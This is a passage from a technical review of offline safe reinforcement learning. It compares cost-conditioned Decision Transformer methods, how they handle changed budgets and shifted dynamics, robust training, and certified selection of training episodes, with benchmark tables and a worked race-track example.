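| Method and tasks | Return, CDT | Cost, CDT | Return, new method | Cost, new method |
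|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS, 8 Bullet tasks, tight budgets | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GAS, 8 Bullet tasks, loose budgets | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Boundary-to-Region, 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Boundary-to-Region, 8 Bullet tasks | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Boundary-to-Region, 9 driving tasks | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| RCDT, 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
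| RCDT, 8 Bullet tasks | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| RCDT, 9 driving tasks | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On the SafetyGymnasium and Bullet tasks, Boundary-to-Region mostly trades return for safety. RCDT improves both, but by less, and it exceeded the budget on 5 of its 34 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT. RCDT's comparison leaves out the four Button tasks, where CDT exceeded the budget by more than half every time in the tests by Su and colleagues. Each cost is also an average over three budgets, so RCDT's cost of 0.99 on the first level of Goal for the Car robot could include a violation at one of them.

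CDT's results help gauge how much these differences mean. On the same eight Bullet tasks with the same three budgets, its average cost was 1.04 in one paper and 0.77 in the other, a larger gap than RCDT's improvement over CDT on those tasks.

### Changing the budget without retraining

These models handle a change of budget better than any other change. Liu, Li and colleagues ran GAS with nine budgets, from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum cost, and its cost stayed below all nine. CDT sometimes exceeded tight limits, mainly those below 30 per cent, and was too cautious with loose ones. RCDT likewise used one trained policy for all three budgets on each task.

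Constraint-adaptive policy switching also handles new budgets without retraining, and it does not use return conditioning. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, its average cost on the eight Bullet tasks with tight budgets was 0.69, about the same as for GAS, but its return was lower, at 0.58 against 0.66.

Budgets can also change mid-episode. Suppose the operator of the dry track starts with (84, 12), the car drives two fast laps, and the budget then drops from 12 to 8. The unspent part of the budget falls from 8 to 4, which allows two more fast laps, but reaching the remaining return target of 64 in the eight laps left requires four. If the operator changes only the cost target, the pair becomes infeasible.

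*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), which avoids this conflict by not using a return target. SDGD is a diffusion planner, a model that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plan remains. The cost limit is an input to the model and determines what kind of plan it generates. Reward guides the noise removal through a gradient, which shows how to change a plan to increase its estimated return.

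In the standard form of gradient guidance, the model proposes a slightly cleaner plan with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ at each step, and the program shifts that mean to

$$\mu + g\,\Sigma\,\nabla \hat R(\mu),$$

where $\hat R$ is the estimated return and $g$ is the strength of the guidance. Reward can therefore improve a plan without the operator having to name an achievable return. In the mid-episode example, the operator would only need to change the cost limit.

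However, the gradient can push a plan towards higher costs. In the lap example, it always pushes towards another fast lap, whatever the budget. SDGD counters this with feasible trajectory relabelling, which reduces the rise in cost caused by reward guidance while preserving the gain in return. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports strong compliance with the cost limits, high returns compared with other methods that met them, and adaptation to new limits without retraining.

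### Built-in targets after a dynamics shift

These successes with new budgets do not show that the methods can handle new dynamics. GAS, Boundary-to-Region and RCDT were all compared with CDT in DSRL environments whose dynamics matched those in the logs. Users' behaviour may have changed a little between data collection and the LinkedIn tests, but Ocejo and colleagues did not measure the effect of such a change.

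On the wet track, the goal functions would still reflect the dry log. Given a cost target of 12, they would predict a return of 84 from six fast laps, but those laps would now cost 24. A return quantile would not reveal the problem either, because the return from each lap has not changed.

Running subtraction can still correct a policy that follows its goals, as it did for a CDT that followed its cost token. The goal functions can also resolve the inconsistent pairs. After one fast lap, for example, ideal goal functions replace the remaining pair (74, 8) with (70, 8), which corresponds to four more fast laps on the dry track. Once three fast laps have used up the budget, the goals correspond to slow laps until the end. The policy then achieves the best possible result on the wet track without new training or trial episodes.

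The correction works because the program observes each cost immediately and the policy can stop incurring costs when it needs to. However, the correction can come too late. Suppose the budget is 10 and each fast lap now costs 4 instead of the 2 recorded in the log. After two fast laps, 2 remains in the budget, so the goal functions allow a third. That lap brings the episode's total cost to 12, which is over budget.

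Training for safety has a similar weakness. Boundary-to-Region would keep dry episodes with six fast laps as safe examples, although the same driving now costs twice the budget. Its safety theorem assumes that the model's implicit cost predictions stay accurate at deployment, and a shift like this violates that assumption. RCDT's cost penalty relies on estimates learned from the log, so it would penalise fast laps as if they still cost 2.

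A predictor that uses recent history can do better if the log covers varied conditions. Suppose one logged day in ten was wet. Before the first lap, there is no history to distinguish a wet day from a dry one, so the model's predictions mostly reflect dry days. If a fast lap then brings a penalty of 4, only wet days match the history, and the model's predictions for the remaining laps shift to reflect wet days. A slow lap brings no penalty on either kind of day, so starting with one would not show whether the track is wet.

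How much this helps depends on the history the model uses. The LinkedIn model uses the last four steps, including past rewards. GAS uses only the current state, the time left and the remaining targets. If every logged day was dry, a model cannot learn from the logs what a cost of 4 implies for the next lap, however long its history, so it would need data from the deployment environment.

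## The case for changing the policy instead of its targets

A target selects among behaviours that the policy has already learned. A better target is enough when the log contains the right behaviour under an out-of-date label, but if the new dynamics require a behaviour that the log does not contain, the operator has to change the policy or the data it learns from.

In the version of the wet track where a slow lap costs 2 and a fast lap costs 4, no mixture of the two fits a budget of 12. Suppose a careful driver records a few wet episodes that include crawling laps, which earn 3 at no cost. Three fast laps and seven crawling laps earn 51 at a cost of 12. Training on the dry log alone gives a policy no basis for crawling, whatever its targets, but a policy also trained on the new episodes can crawl.

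A handful of new episodes is rarely enough to train a good policy, so several methods combine a small log from the deployment environment with the much larger log from the training environment. This goes further than Safe-CDT, which adds LoRA finetuning to its scheduled targets. The old episodes record the outcomes of actions before the dynamics changed, so a method has to correct their labels or discard the misleading episodes.

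### Rewriting the returns in the old log

DARA, an earlier method, corrects the rewards. To each reward in the old log it adds

$$\eta\,\big[\log P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a) - \log P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)\big],$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. A transition that is ten times rarer in the deployment environment loses about $2.3\eta$. Two classifiers that learn to tell old data from new data supply the difference between the logarithms, so nobody has to know the probabilities themselves.

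*Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that DARA's correction does not suit return-conditioned policies. DARA aims at a single best policy, but a Decision Transformer contains a different policy for every return target. The paper's method, REAG, therefore rewrites the returns.

The idea follows from the Bayes formula for a conditioned policy. Suppose the same logged behaviour produced both logs. The two conditioned policies then agree at every target if, after each state and action, the returns have the same distribution in both logs. REAG achieves this by replacing each old return $g$ with the new return of the same rank:

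$$\psi(g) = G_{\text{new}}^{-1}\big(G_{\text{old}}(g; s,a);\, s,a\big),$$

where $G(g; s,a)$ is the share of returns after $s$ and $a$ that are at most $g$. If a return beats 70 per cent of the old returns, REAG relabels it with the return that beats 70 per cent of the new ones. Those distributions are hard to estimate, so the practical version treats them as Gaussian, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$:

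$$\psi(g) = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(g - \mu_{\text{old}}).$$

Wang and colleagues do not consider safety costs, but the same rule would correct the cost labels on the original wet track, where slow laps have no cost. The driver who tossed a coin before every lap had an average cost of 10 on the dry track, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Both numbers double on the wet track. An episode with three fast laps had a cost of 6 in the old log, and its new label is $20 + 2 \times (6 - 10) = 12$. This puts the pair (72, 12) into the training data, as finetuning on wet-track episodes would. The new label is exact because the cost of every fast lap has doubled and nothing else has changed.

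To estimate the means, Wang and colleagues train one Conservative Q-Learning model on each log. For the standard deviations, they sample several actions in a state and measure how much the estimated values of those actions differ. This measures how much the choice of action matters, but the standard deviation in the formula is the spread of returns after one particular action. For example, the returns after one action can vary widely even in a state where all actions are equally good on average. They also clip the ratio of the two standard deviations, because extreme values make training unstable.

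Their theorem assumes the ideal transformation, not the Gaussian one, and a nearly deterministic deployment environment. Let $N_{\text{old}}$ and $N_{\text{new}}$ be the numbers of episodes in the two logs. Leaving constants aside, the part of the error bound that comes from limited data changes from

$$N_{\text{new}}^{-1/4} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{N_{\text{old}} + N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}/m + N_{\text{new}}}\,\big(N_{\text{old}} + N_{\text{new}}\big)^{-1/4} .$$

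Here $m$ is the largest ratio, across states, of the logged behaviour's visit frequency in the deployment environment to its visit frequency in the training environment. If $m = 1$ and the old log is ten times the size of the new one, adding the old log shrinks this term by 45 per cent. If $m = 2$, the fraction in front is 1.83 and the improvement disappears. So the theorem supports using old data only when the shift has little effect on how often the logged behaviour visits each state.

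The experiments used three simulated robots, Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The old log came from robots with one body part at half its normal mass, or with random noise in the action of one joint. The deployment environment was the standard robot, and the new log contained a tenth of the usual number of episodes from it. Wang and colleagues applied REAG to the Decision Transformer and to two variants of it, Reinformer and QT. Reinformer aims for the highest return achievable from each state, and QT adds value estimates to the training. The table gives normalised returns averaged over 18 combinations of robot, data quality and shift.

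| Model | Both logs, returns unchanged | REAG | DARA's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 62.5 | 65.8 | 64.2 |
| Reinformer | 61.8 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| QT | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.2 |

REAG raised 42 of the 54 individual scores, but most of the gains were small. Its losses with Reinformer on one Walker2D dataset cancelled out Reinformer's gains elsewhere. Performance also fell as the difference in body mass grew.

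Adding old data can also lower performance. On Walker2D, a Decision Transformer trained only on the small new log scored 34.5 with data of mixed quality and 107.2 with data that included expert episodes. When Wang and colleagues added the old log from the lighter robot, the mixed-quality score rose to 73.7, but the score with expert episodes fell to 84.4. REAG raised the latter to only 88.2. An operator with a small but good log from the deployment environment might do better without the old one.

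REAG needs no simulator and no trial episodes, but someone has to collect the new log, and doing so may itself be risky.

### Choosing which parts of the old log to keep

REAG keeps every old episode, including those that pass through states the new dynamics would rarely produce. *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift*, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, describes a method that filters old episodes by similarity to the deployment environment rather than by safety.

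1. The program cuts the old log into short fragments and encodes each state as a list of features.
2. It compares the states in each old fragment with those in the new log, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two collections of points. It keeps a fixed share of the fragments, those with the smallest distance.
3. Within those fragments, it compares each transition with the transitions in the new log. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection of points to another, and gives each old transition a mismatch $c_i$.
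4. It weights each transition in proportion to $e^{-\eta c_i}$, so the worse the match, the less the transition counts.
5. It trains value estimates and a transformer on the new log and the weighted old data together.

At each step, the transformer receives an advantage instead of a target return (the return-to-go). The advantage, $A = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than what is usual for that state. At run time, a small network predicts a suitable advantage from the current state. Operators therefore can't ask for an impossible return, but they also can't lower the target if the policy proves too risky.

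The accompanying theorem limits the Bellman error, the average inconsistency between the value estimates and what happens one step later in the deployment environment:

$$\text{Bellman error} \;\le\; \varepsilon_V + \beta\,(R_1\Delta_m + R_2\Delta_w) + 4\beta\,\varepsilon_H .$$

Here, $\beta$ is the share of old data in the mixture, $\Delta_m$ is the largest state mismatch among the fragments that remain, and $\Delta_w$ is the remaining mismatch between transitions. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are constants, and the $\varepsilon$ terms cover errors in the value estimates and the encoding. The bound explains why the method both filters fragments and weights transitions. The bound does not guarantee a return, which would require stronger assumptions about how well the data cover the policy's behaviour.

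The tests covered four robots under three kinds of shift, with 36 tasks for each kind. Every new log had only 5,000 transitions. The table shows average normalised returns for Target-Aligned Fusion and for OTDF, the strongest competitor, which also uses optimal transport to match transitions but does not filter fragments first.

| What changed | Target-Aligned Fusion | OTDF | Tasks on which Target-Aligned Fusion was best |
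|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the robot's limbs | 57.7 | 35.4 | 31 of 36 |
| Range of its joints | 52.8 | 43.0 | 24 of 36 |
| Gravity | 37.4 | 32.2 | 19 of 36 |

An ordinary Decision Transformer averaged only 21.1 when the limbs changed and 18.9 when the joints changed. Much of the method's success comes from filtering. On one Hopper task with altered joints, the full method scored 66.5, filtering alone scored 64.2 and weighting alone scored 17.3.

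The first row may overstate the method's advantage. A separate test varied a coefficient that controls how strongly the value estimates steer the transformer. For all four limb-change tasks in that test, the best score from a single training run matches the main result exactly, including the standard deviation, although the main results are supposed to average five runs. This suggests that the main results use the best coefficient for each task, while the competing methods kept their recommended settings. On one Hopper task, the method scored 93.5 with the best coefficient and 56.5 with the default, but no competitor scored above 13.0, so it would have won with either.

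The evidence that advantages work better than return targets is also mixed. Replacing the advantages with returns-to-go lowered the score from 59.2 to 52.2 on one task and from 66.5 to 64.6 on another. On a third, the score fell from 78.5 to 49.7, but in the main results the full method scored only 56.2 on that task, with a standard deviation of 28.5.

The matching compares states, actions, rewards and next states, but not safety costs. A fast lap on the original wet track earns the same reward as before. So unless the recorded states show the car crossing the edge line, fast dry laps would look the same as fast wet ones and keep their full weight.

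### Training for a shift before it happens

An operator may have no data from the new conditions, or the conditions may change again after training, as when a robot's parts wear out. Robust training prepares a policy for a range of possible dynamics, usually by making it do well under the worst of them.

DROCO, the method in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, learns from a large log of a modified robot and a log of the standard one, and then allows for further changes to the standard robot. It trains several models on the standard robot's log to predict the next state. For each transition in the modified robot's log, it asks what those models would have predicted, and sets the value of the action to

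$$r + \gamma\Big(V(s') - w\,\big[V(s') - \min_i V(\hat s_i)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\hat s_i$ is the next state that model $i$ predicts, $\gamma$ discounts future reward, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the logged next state has a value of 10 and the models predict states worth 9, 8 and 6. With $w = 1$ the program uses the lowest value, 6, and with $w = 0.5$ it uses 8. The penalty therefore lowers the estimated value of actions whose outcome could be much worse under slightly different dynamics.

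After training with data from robots with restricted joints, DROCO averaged 69.1 over 16 tasks on the unaltered standard robots, and OTDF averaged 60.6. On HalfCheetah with expert data, however, OTDF scored 79.6, 12 points more than DROCO. Under the mildest change to the joints, OTDF lost far more of its score, so DROCO led by at least 14 points.

DROCO performed worse under changes to the robot's body, which the paper attributes to the lack of altered bodies in the training data. So DROCO does not require the exact shift to be known, but it works better when the training data includes examples of that kind of shift. It has no return target and does not handle safety costs.

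*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (ARDT; Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) keeps the return target but makes it pessimistic. It treats disturbances as the moves of an opponent. In the paper's example, the policy chooses action A or B and the opponent replies. Either action can return 6 if the opponent replies badly, but against the opponent's best reply, A returns 0 and B returns 1. An ordinary Decision Transformer with a target of 6 will often choose A, because some logged episodes reached 6 that way. Labelling each action with its average return, as ESPER does, does even worse in this case, because the logged opponent replied at random and A has the higher average.

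Tang and colleagues show that, if the transitions are deterministic, a conditioned policy reaches its target return when the opponent behaves as it did in the logged episodes that reached that return. The opponent was at its weakest in those episodes, so the policy can fall short against a stronger opponent at deployment.

ARDT therefore replaces each return-to-go with a worst-case one. It trains two value estimates in turn with expectile regression, which GAS also uses for its goal functions. One estimate uses an expectile of 0.01 to approximate the minimum over the opponent's replies, and the other uses an expectile of 0.99 to approximate the maximum over the policy's next actions. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels. In the example, A gets a label of 0 and B a label of 1, so a high target selects B. Tang and colleagues report that in small games where the log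 covered every possibility, ARDT could find the strategy with the best worst case. In larger games and robot tasks with partial coverage, it had higher worst-case returns than other Decision Transformer methods.

ARDT needs no data from the deployment environment and no simulator, but its minimum covers only replies that appear in the log. Suppose someone applied it to costs in the lap example and treated the weather as the opponent. If the log included some wet days, each fast lap would be labeled with the wet cost of 4, and a cost target of 12 would lead to three fast laps. That is the best choice in the rain, but on a dry day it uses half the budget and earns 72 instead of a possible 84. If every logged day were dry, the label would stay at 2 and the policy would still drive six fast laps in the rain.

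### How much robust training helps

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 configurations, each a particular kind and strength of disturbance. The tasks involved walking robots, manipulation, navigation and driving. They froze every policy after training and ran 20 episodes per condition for each of five training runs.

The robust algorithms outscored the standard ones at all four levels of disturbance, but their lead on a normalised scale fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest, where both groups scored much lower. The two groups build on different base algorithms, which may account for part of the gap.

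Chen and colleagues compared each robust algorithm with its own base algorithm. Those that interacted with an environment during training often improved a lot, while most that learned from a fixed log improved little. They suggest that fixed logs may not cover the disturbances in the tests, and that offline methods are already cautious, which leaves less room for improvement. These results are discouraging for policies like CDT, which also learn from a fixed log, although none of the algorithms compared is return-conditioned, as CDT is.

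Algorithms that modelled or simulated changed dynamics during training did best under changed dynamics. One of these, domain randomisation, trains a policy in a simulator while varying physical properties such as friction, so it needs a simulator and a range for each property that includes the real value. For other disturbances, an algorithm's intended purpose predicted its performance less well. For example, an algorithm designed for errors in the policy's observations also did best when something altered the policy's actions.

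In two tests that combined several disturbances, changed dynamics did the most damage of any one. Together, the disturbances cut the scores of the strongest offline and online robust algorithms to less than half their normal level.

In a further test, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer while keeping a safety cost for joint strain within a budget. One policy was trained with domain randomisation and another with SPiDR, which trains several models under different physical conditions and adds a penalty to the cost wherever they disagree about the next state. Both policies reached 99.6 per cent task performance, but the first exceeded the budget in every episode and the second in 16 per cent of episodes. A policy can therefore keep its return when the dynamics change and still exceed its cost budget, unless the training also makes the cost robust.

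### Steering a frozen policy without its targets

Closed-form steering, proposed in April 2026, is an alternative to both retraining the policy and choosing a better target. It uses a direct formula to adjust the policy after training. Its experiments change the reward, and the paper covers changed transitions only in an appendix. A method that relies on old data can handle a changed reward more easily than changed transitions, because the logged transitions are still accurate.

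Another option is to change the history that the policy sees. A Decision Transformer chooses actions partly from its recent steps, so a suitable made-up history at the start of an episode can influence its next actions, much as a prompt influences a language model. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, AISTATS 2026) uses the policy itself to write this prompt. It pairs the policy with a world model, which predicts the next state, to generate whole episodes without a simulator.

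The method treats familiar situations as safe. It estimates how often the policy would visit each state-action pair, $\hat\rho(s,a)$, and defines the pair's energy as $-\log\hat\rho(s,a)$, which is high for rare pairs. It also uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that does not rise while a system stays stable.

1. From the starting state, the program imagines $N$ episodes and records the highest energy in each.
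2. It picks the episode whose highest energy is lowest, and takes the $K$ steps up to that peak as a provisional prompt.
3. It imagines $M$ more episodes that begin with this prompt, and counts the steps in each that satisfy the Lyapunov condition.
4. It takes $K$ steps from the episode with the highest count, and places them before the real episode as the final prompt.

The method doesn't change the policy's parameters and needs no cost data. Five imagined episodes in the first step worked about as well as a hundred.

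On 12 SafetyGymnasium tasks, the prompt lowered CDT's average normalised cost from 1.18 to 0.895 with almost no change in return. On eight Bullet tasks, the cost fell from 1.04 to 0.37, but the return halved, from 0.68 to 0.34. Simply imitating safe episodes on those tasks gave a return of 0.52 with a cost of 0.82, so the prompt seems to have made CDT much more cautious than necessary.

Part of the benefit came from having any prompt at all. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, an ordinary Decision Transformer had an average cost of 1.242 without a prompt, 1.125 with random prompts and 1.033 with prompts chosen by the method, so random prompts achieved more than half of the reduction.

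Han and colleagues present the method as a response to shifts at deployment, but they report results only on standard benchmark tasks and don't test altered dynamics. A shift would undermine the method in two ways. The world model learned the old dynamics, so its imagined episodes would still follow them. Familiar behaviour is also safe only if the logged behaviour was safe and remains safe after the shift. On the original wet track, for example, the most familiar episode has five fast laps. It cost 10 in the log, within the budget of 12, but now costs 20.

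## Does moving the cost target move the cost?

Recalibration can work only if the realised cost responds to the targets and some pair of targets brings it within the budget. If such a pair exists, the operator can keep the policy frozen and search for it. If none exists, searching only adds risky episodes, and the operator has to change the policy or its training data.

The slope of a sweep is the change in realised cost for each point added to the cost target. A slope of 1 means that cost rises as much as the target, and a slope of 0 means that the target has no effect. Safety depends on the level of the cost rather than the slope. A policy whose cost is always 5 is safe with a budget of 20 even though its slope is 0, while one whose cost drops from 65 to 52 in response to its target is still unsafe with a budget of 25.

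### Sweeps in which the cost responds

In the original 2023 CDT sweep, Liu and colleagues found that the realised cost followed the cost target closely and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest cost in the log, CDT's cost levelled off. A simpler imitation policy that took the cost target as an extra input did worse in that range. Its cost rose sharply on Car-Run, and its returns were lower on the other tasks.

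The log was well suited to this test because, for many cost levels, it included episodes from a policy trained to perform well at about that level.

A related model takes a different safety target, a score for how well the rest of the episode will satisfy a rule written in temporal logic. *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that realised scores correlate strongly with requested scores, and that the curve again flattens beyond some point. In most environments, the policy stayed safe even when the requested score was negative, which amounts to asking for a violation.

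Wachi and colleagues found a looser relation when they plotted realised cost against the cost target for their own CDT policies. Some policies exceeded the target, some fell far below it, and some did one or the other depending on where the target was set. The errors still followed a pattern, which PLS relies on.

These papers present their sweeps in graphs and prose, but Haroon and Fleming give numbers in *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026). They trained CDT on each task's full log and then ran it at several cost targets, with 100 episodes per setting and three training runs. The table covers the twelve tasks on which at least one target was safe. The lowest target was 2 for the five tasks with a budget of 10, and 5 for the rest.

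| Task | Budget | Cost at lowest target | Cost at target equal to budget | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 20 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 20 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| Ant-Velocity | 20 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 0.49 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 20 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 0.17 |
| Swimmer-Velocity | 20 | 6.9 | 21.5 | 0.97 |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 0.45 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 10.2 | 32.2 | 1.10 |
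| Ball-Run | 10 | 7.4 | 14.3 | 0.86 |
| Ball-Circle | 10 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 0.59 |
| Car-Circle | 10 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Car-Run | 10 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 0.50 |
| Drone-Run | 10 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.34 |

The 2023 sweep also included Car-Circle, Car-Run and Drone-Run. Their slopes were 0.3 to 0.5, so the cost did move with the target, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 points for each point the target moved.

The Ball-Run results support recalibration. A target of 5 led to a cost of 13.3, and lowering the target to 2 reduced the cost to 7.4, so the target was useful for controlling the cost even though it didn't predict it accurately. On some tasks, lowering the target also sacrificed little return. On PointCircle2, lowering it from 25 to 5 cut the cost by 22 points and the return only from 40.9 to 40.2.

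### Sweeps in which it does not

Haroon and Fleming found no safe cost target on the eight Goal and Button tasks, which all have a budget of 25. The last two columns show the cost of plain imitation, which takes no targets, when trained on the whole log and when trained only on the episodes within budget.

| Task | CDT, target 5 | CDT, target 25 | Slope | Imitation, whole log | Imitation, safe episodes |
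|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 40.9 | 37.8 | −0.16 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| CarGoal2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 0.15 | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 30.3 | 35.7 | 0.27 | 36.9 | 12.6 |
| PointGoal2 | 51.7 | 64.8 | 0.66 | 76.6 | 21.4 |
| PointButton1 | 100.4 | 101.2 | 0.04 | 50.9 | 19.9 |
| PointButton2 | 103.3 | 97.0 | −0.32 | 66.6 | 32.9 |
| CarButton1 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 0.39 | 43.4 | 22.3 |
| CarButton2 | 114.9 | 112.9 | −0.10 | 45.2 | 22.3 |

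In the paper's table, the cost on CarGoal1 was slightly higher at the strictest target (40.9) than at the loosest (37.8). The text describes the cost as moving from 40.9 to 37.8, which is easy to misread as a small fall when the target is tightened.

A difference of 3 points is probably noise. In a separate evaluation at a target of 25, CDT's cost on CarGoal1 was 36.9, with a 95 per cent interval of ±10 points. On PointButton1, two evaluations at that target gave 101.2 and 116.5. So the sweep can't show that a stricter target raises the cost on CarGoal1. But a slope of 1 would have cut the cost by 20 points, and there was no drop close to that size. The cost on PointGoal2 did fall with the target, with a slope of 0.66, but its lowest value was still twice the budget.

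The positive and negative results come from different tasks, so they do not contradict each other. Liu and colleagues ran their 2023 sweep on Run and Circle tasks, and Wachi and colleagues tested PLS on Run, Circle and velocity tasks. Neither set included Goal or Button tasks.

### What the log has to contain

Haroon and Fleming conclude that the Goal and Button logs lack the trade-off the operator wants. CDT fits a frontier of returns and costs that the data don't contain, so lowering the cost target cannot produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

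The logs do contain safe episodes, however, and policies that imitated only those episodes stayed within budget on seven of the eight tasks. The logs seem to lack safe episodes with a high return. On CarGoal1, CDT's return was 24.8 to 26.1 across the sweep, while the policy that imitated safe episodes had a return of 10.1.

The Bayes formula for a conditioned policy shows how a cost target can lose its effect. The factor by which the targets reweight a logged action splits in two:

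$$\frac{f(R, C \mid x, a)}{f(R, C \mid x)} = \frac{f(R \mid x, a)}{f(R \mid x)} \cdot \frac{f(C \mid R, x, a)}{f(C \mid R, x)} .$$

Only the last fraction contains the cost target $C$. If the cost does not depend on the next action among logged episodes with the requested return, that fraction is 1 and the ideal policy is the same at every cost target.

Moving the cost target could leave the cost unchanged if every high-return episode involved the same risky driving and chance decided how many hazards the car hit. The Goal tasks place their hazards at random, and Liu and colleagues warn that very random tasks can produce high-return, low-cost episodes through lucky starting conditions. Asking the policy for such an episode doesn't change where the hazards are. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Goal and Button tasks.

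If it is, the return target may be raising the cost. A policy that imitated the whole CarGoal1 log, with no targets, had a cost of 22.4, which is within budget. CDT had a higher cost than this kind of imitation on six of the eight tasks, whatever its cost target. Lowering the return target might therefore reduce the cost where lowering the cost target did not, but the sweep varied only the cost target.

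Failure at one return target doesn't prove that no safe pair of return and cost targets exists. In Wachi and colleagues' tests on Ant-Circle, the CDT policy's cost was more than twice its budget when the return target was set to the highest logged return. PLS, which could change both targets, found a safe pair.

### Certified selection of training episodes

Haroon and Fleming propose changing the training data as a remedy. Their method picks out episodes that look safe, tests the selection statistically, and trains a policy on it.

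1. A network learns a safety value $V(s)$ for each state from pairs of short clips. For each pair, it is told only which clip is safer. Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(\sum V(s^+) - \sum V(s^-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the sums run over the safer and the less safe clip.
2. The program scores every logged episode by its average $V$.
3. Someone labels 200 randomly chosen episodes as over or within budget.
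4. The program considers the top 15 per cent of episodes by score and tests whether too many are over budget. If the selection passes, it tries a larger one, and it stops at the first failure.
5. A policy trains on the largest selection that passed.

The method selects whole episodes because safe behaviour often depends on many steps in a row. In a constructed example from the paper, every step offers a safe and a risky action, and the state does not record earlier choices. Suppose 20 per cent of logged episodes contain only safe actions, and the rest contain the safe action 70 per cent of the time. The safe action then makes up 76 per cent of the logged actions at each step. A policy that imitates the whole log completes 20 steps without a risky action only 0.4 per cent of the time, whereas one that imitates only the safe episodes always does.

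The test in step 4 starts from the assumption that the selection is bad. Let the selection contain $N$ episodes, of which $m$ have labels and $k$ of those are over budget. With a permitted share $\alpha$ of over-budget episodes, the p-value is

$$p = F_{\text{hyp}}\big(k;\; N,\; \lfloor \alpha N \rfloor + 1,\; m\big).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of finding $k$ or fewer over-budget episodes among $m$ random draws if the selection contained just one more over-budget episode than $\alpha$ allows. The selection passes if $p \le \delta$. Haroon and Fleming set $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$. If a selection has 150 episodes, 30 of them labelled, and 4 of the 30 are over budget, then $p = 0.07$ and the selection passes. If 5 are over budget, $p = 0.16$ and it fails.

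The chance of certifying a selection that breaks the limit is at most 10 per cent. That chance is over all possible draws of the 200 labels, including those that produce no certificate, so a certificate on a task that rarely gets one deserves little trust. On Ant-Velocity, fewer than 1 per cent of repeated draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. The guarantee also covers only the training data, not the cost of the policy trained on it.

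Four of the fifteen main tasks received a certificate: HalfCheetah-Velocity, Walker2d-Velocity, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on three certified selections for each of these tasks, three times per selection, and all 36 runs stayed within budget. They had to switch off CDT's relabelling, which needs a full range of costs. CDT without relabelling did worse on the full CarGoal1 log, so switching it off does not explain the improvement.

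They also tried a looser limit of $\alpha = 0.40$. The table combines both sets of results for CarGoal1, where the budget is 25.

| Training data | Share of episodes over budget | CDT's return | CDT's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selections at α = 0.25 | 17.5% | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| | 20.6% | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| | 25.1% | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| Selections at α = 0.40 | 29% | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| | 32% | 15.5 | 18.9 |
| | 36% | 23.2 | 36.2 |
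| Full log, no relabelling | – | 28.1 | 52.1 |
| Full log, with relabelling | – | 26.1 | 36.9 |

CDT's cost changed by 31 points when the selection of episodes changed, but by 3 when the cost target changed on the full log. Return fell along with cost. On the selection with the fewest over-budget episodes, CDT's return was less than a third of its full-log return, and nearly three quarters of the budget went unused.

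The relation was less regular elsewhere. On PointGoal2, the cost fell from 27.0 to 14.2 and then rose to 33.3 as the over-budget share rose from 26 to 32 to 37 per cent. On the eight tasks that received a certificate at the looser limit, CDT was within budget on 14 of 24 selections and plain imitation on 22. Haroon and Fleming suggest that imitation averages over the few bad episodes, while a return-conditioned policy selects for them because they have high returns.

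Retraining made CDT safe, but it has not been shown to restore the target's control over cost, because a policy with a cost of 7 at every target would give the same results. A selection with few high-cost episodes may further narrow the range of costs that changing the target can produce.

Car-Run is an exception in the other direction. CDT exceeded the budget of 10 in all three runs when trained on one certified selection, and in one of three when trained on a purer one. When it was trained on the full log, a cost target of 2 brought its average cost down to 7.7. Haroon and Fleming attribute the failures to CDT's return conditioning, because imitating the whole Car-Run log was safe. By that reasoning, CarGoal1 should also be an exception, since imitating its whole log also stayed within budget, but the certified selections worked there.

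### Reconciling the two 2026 results

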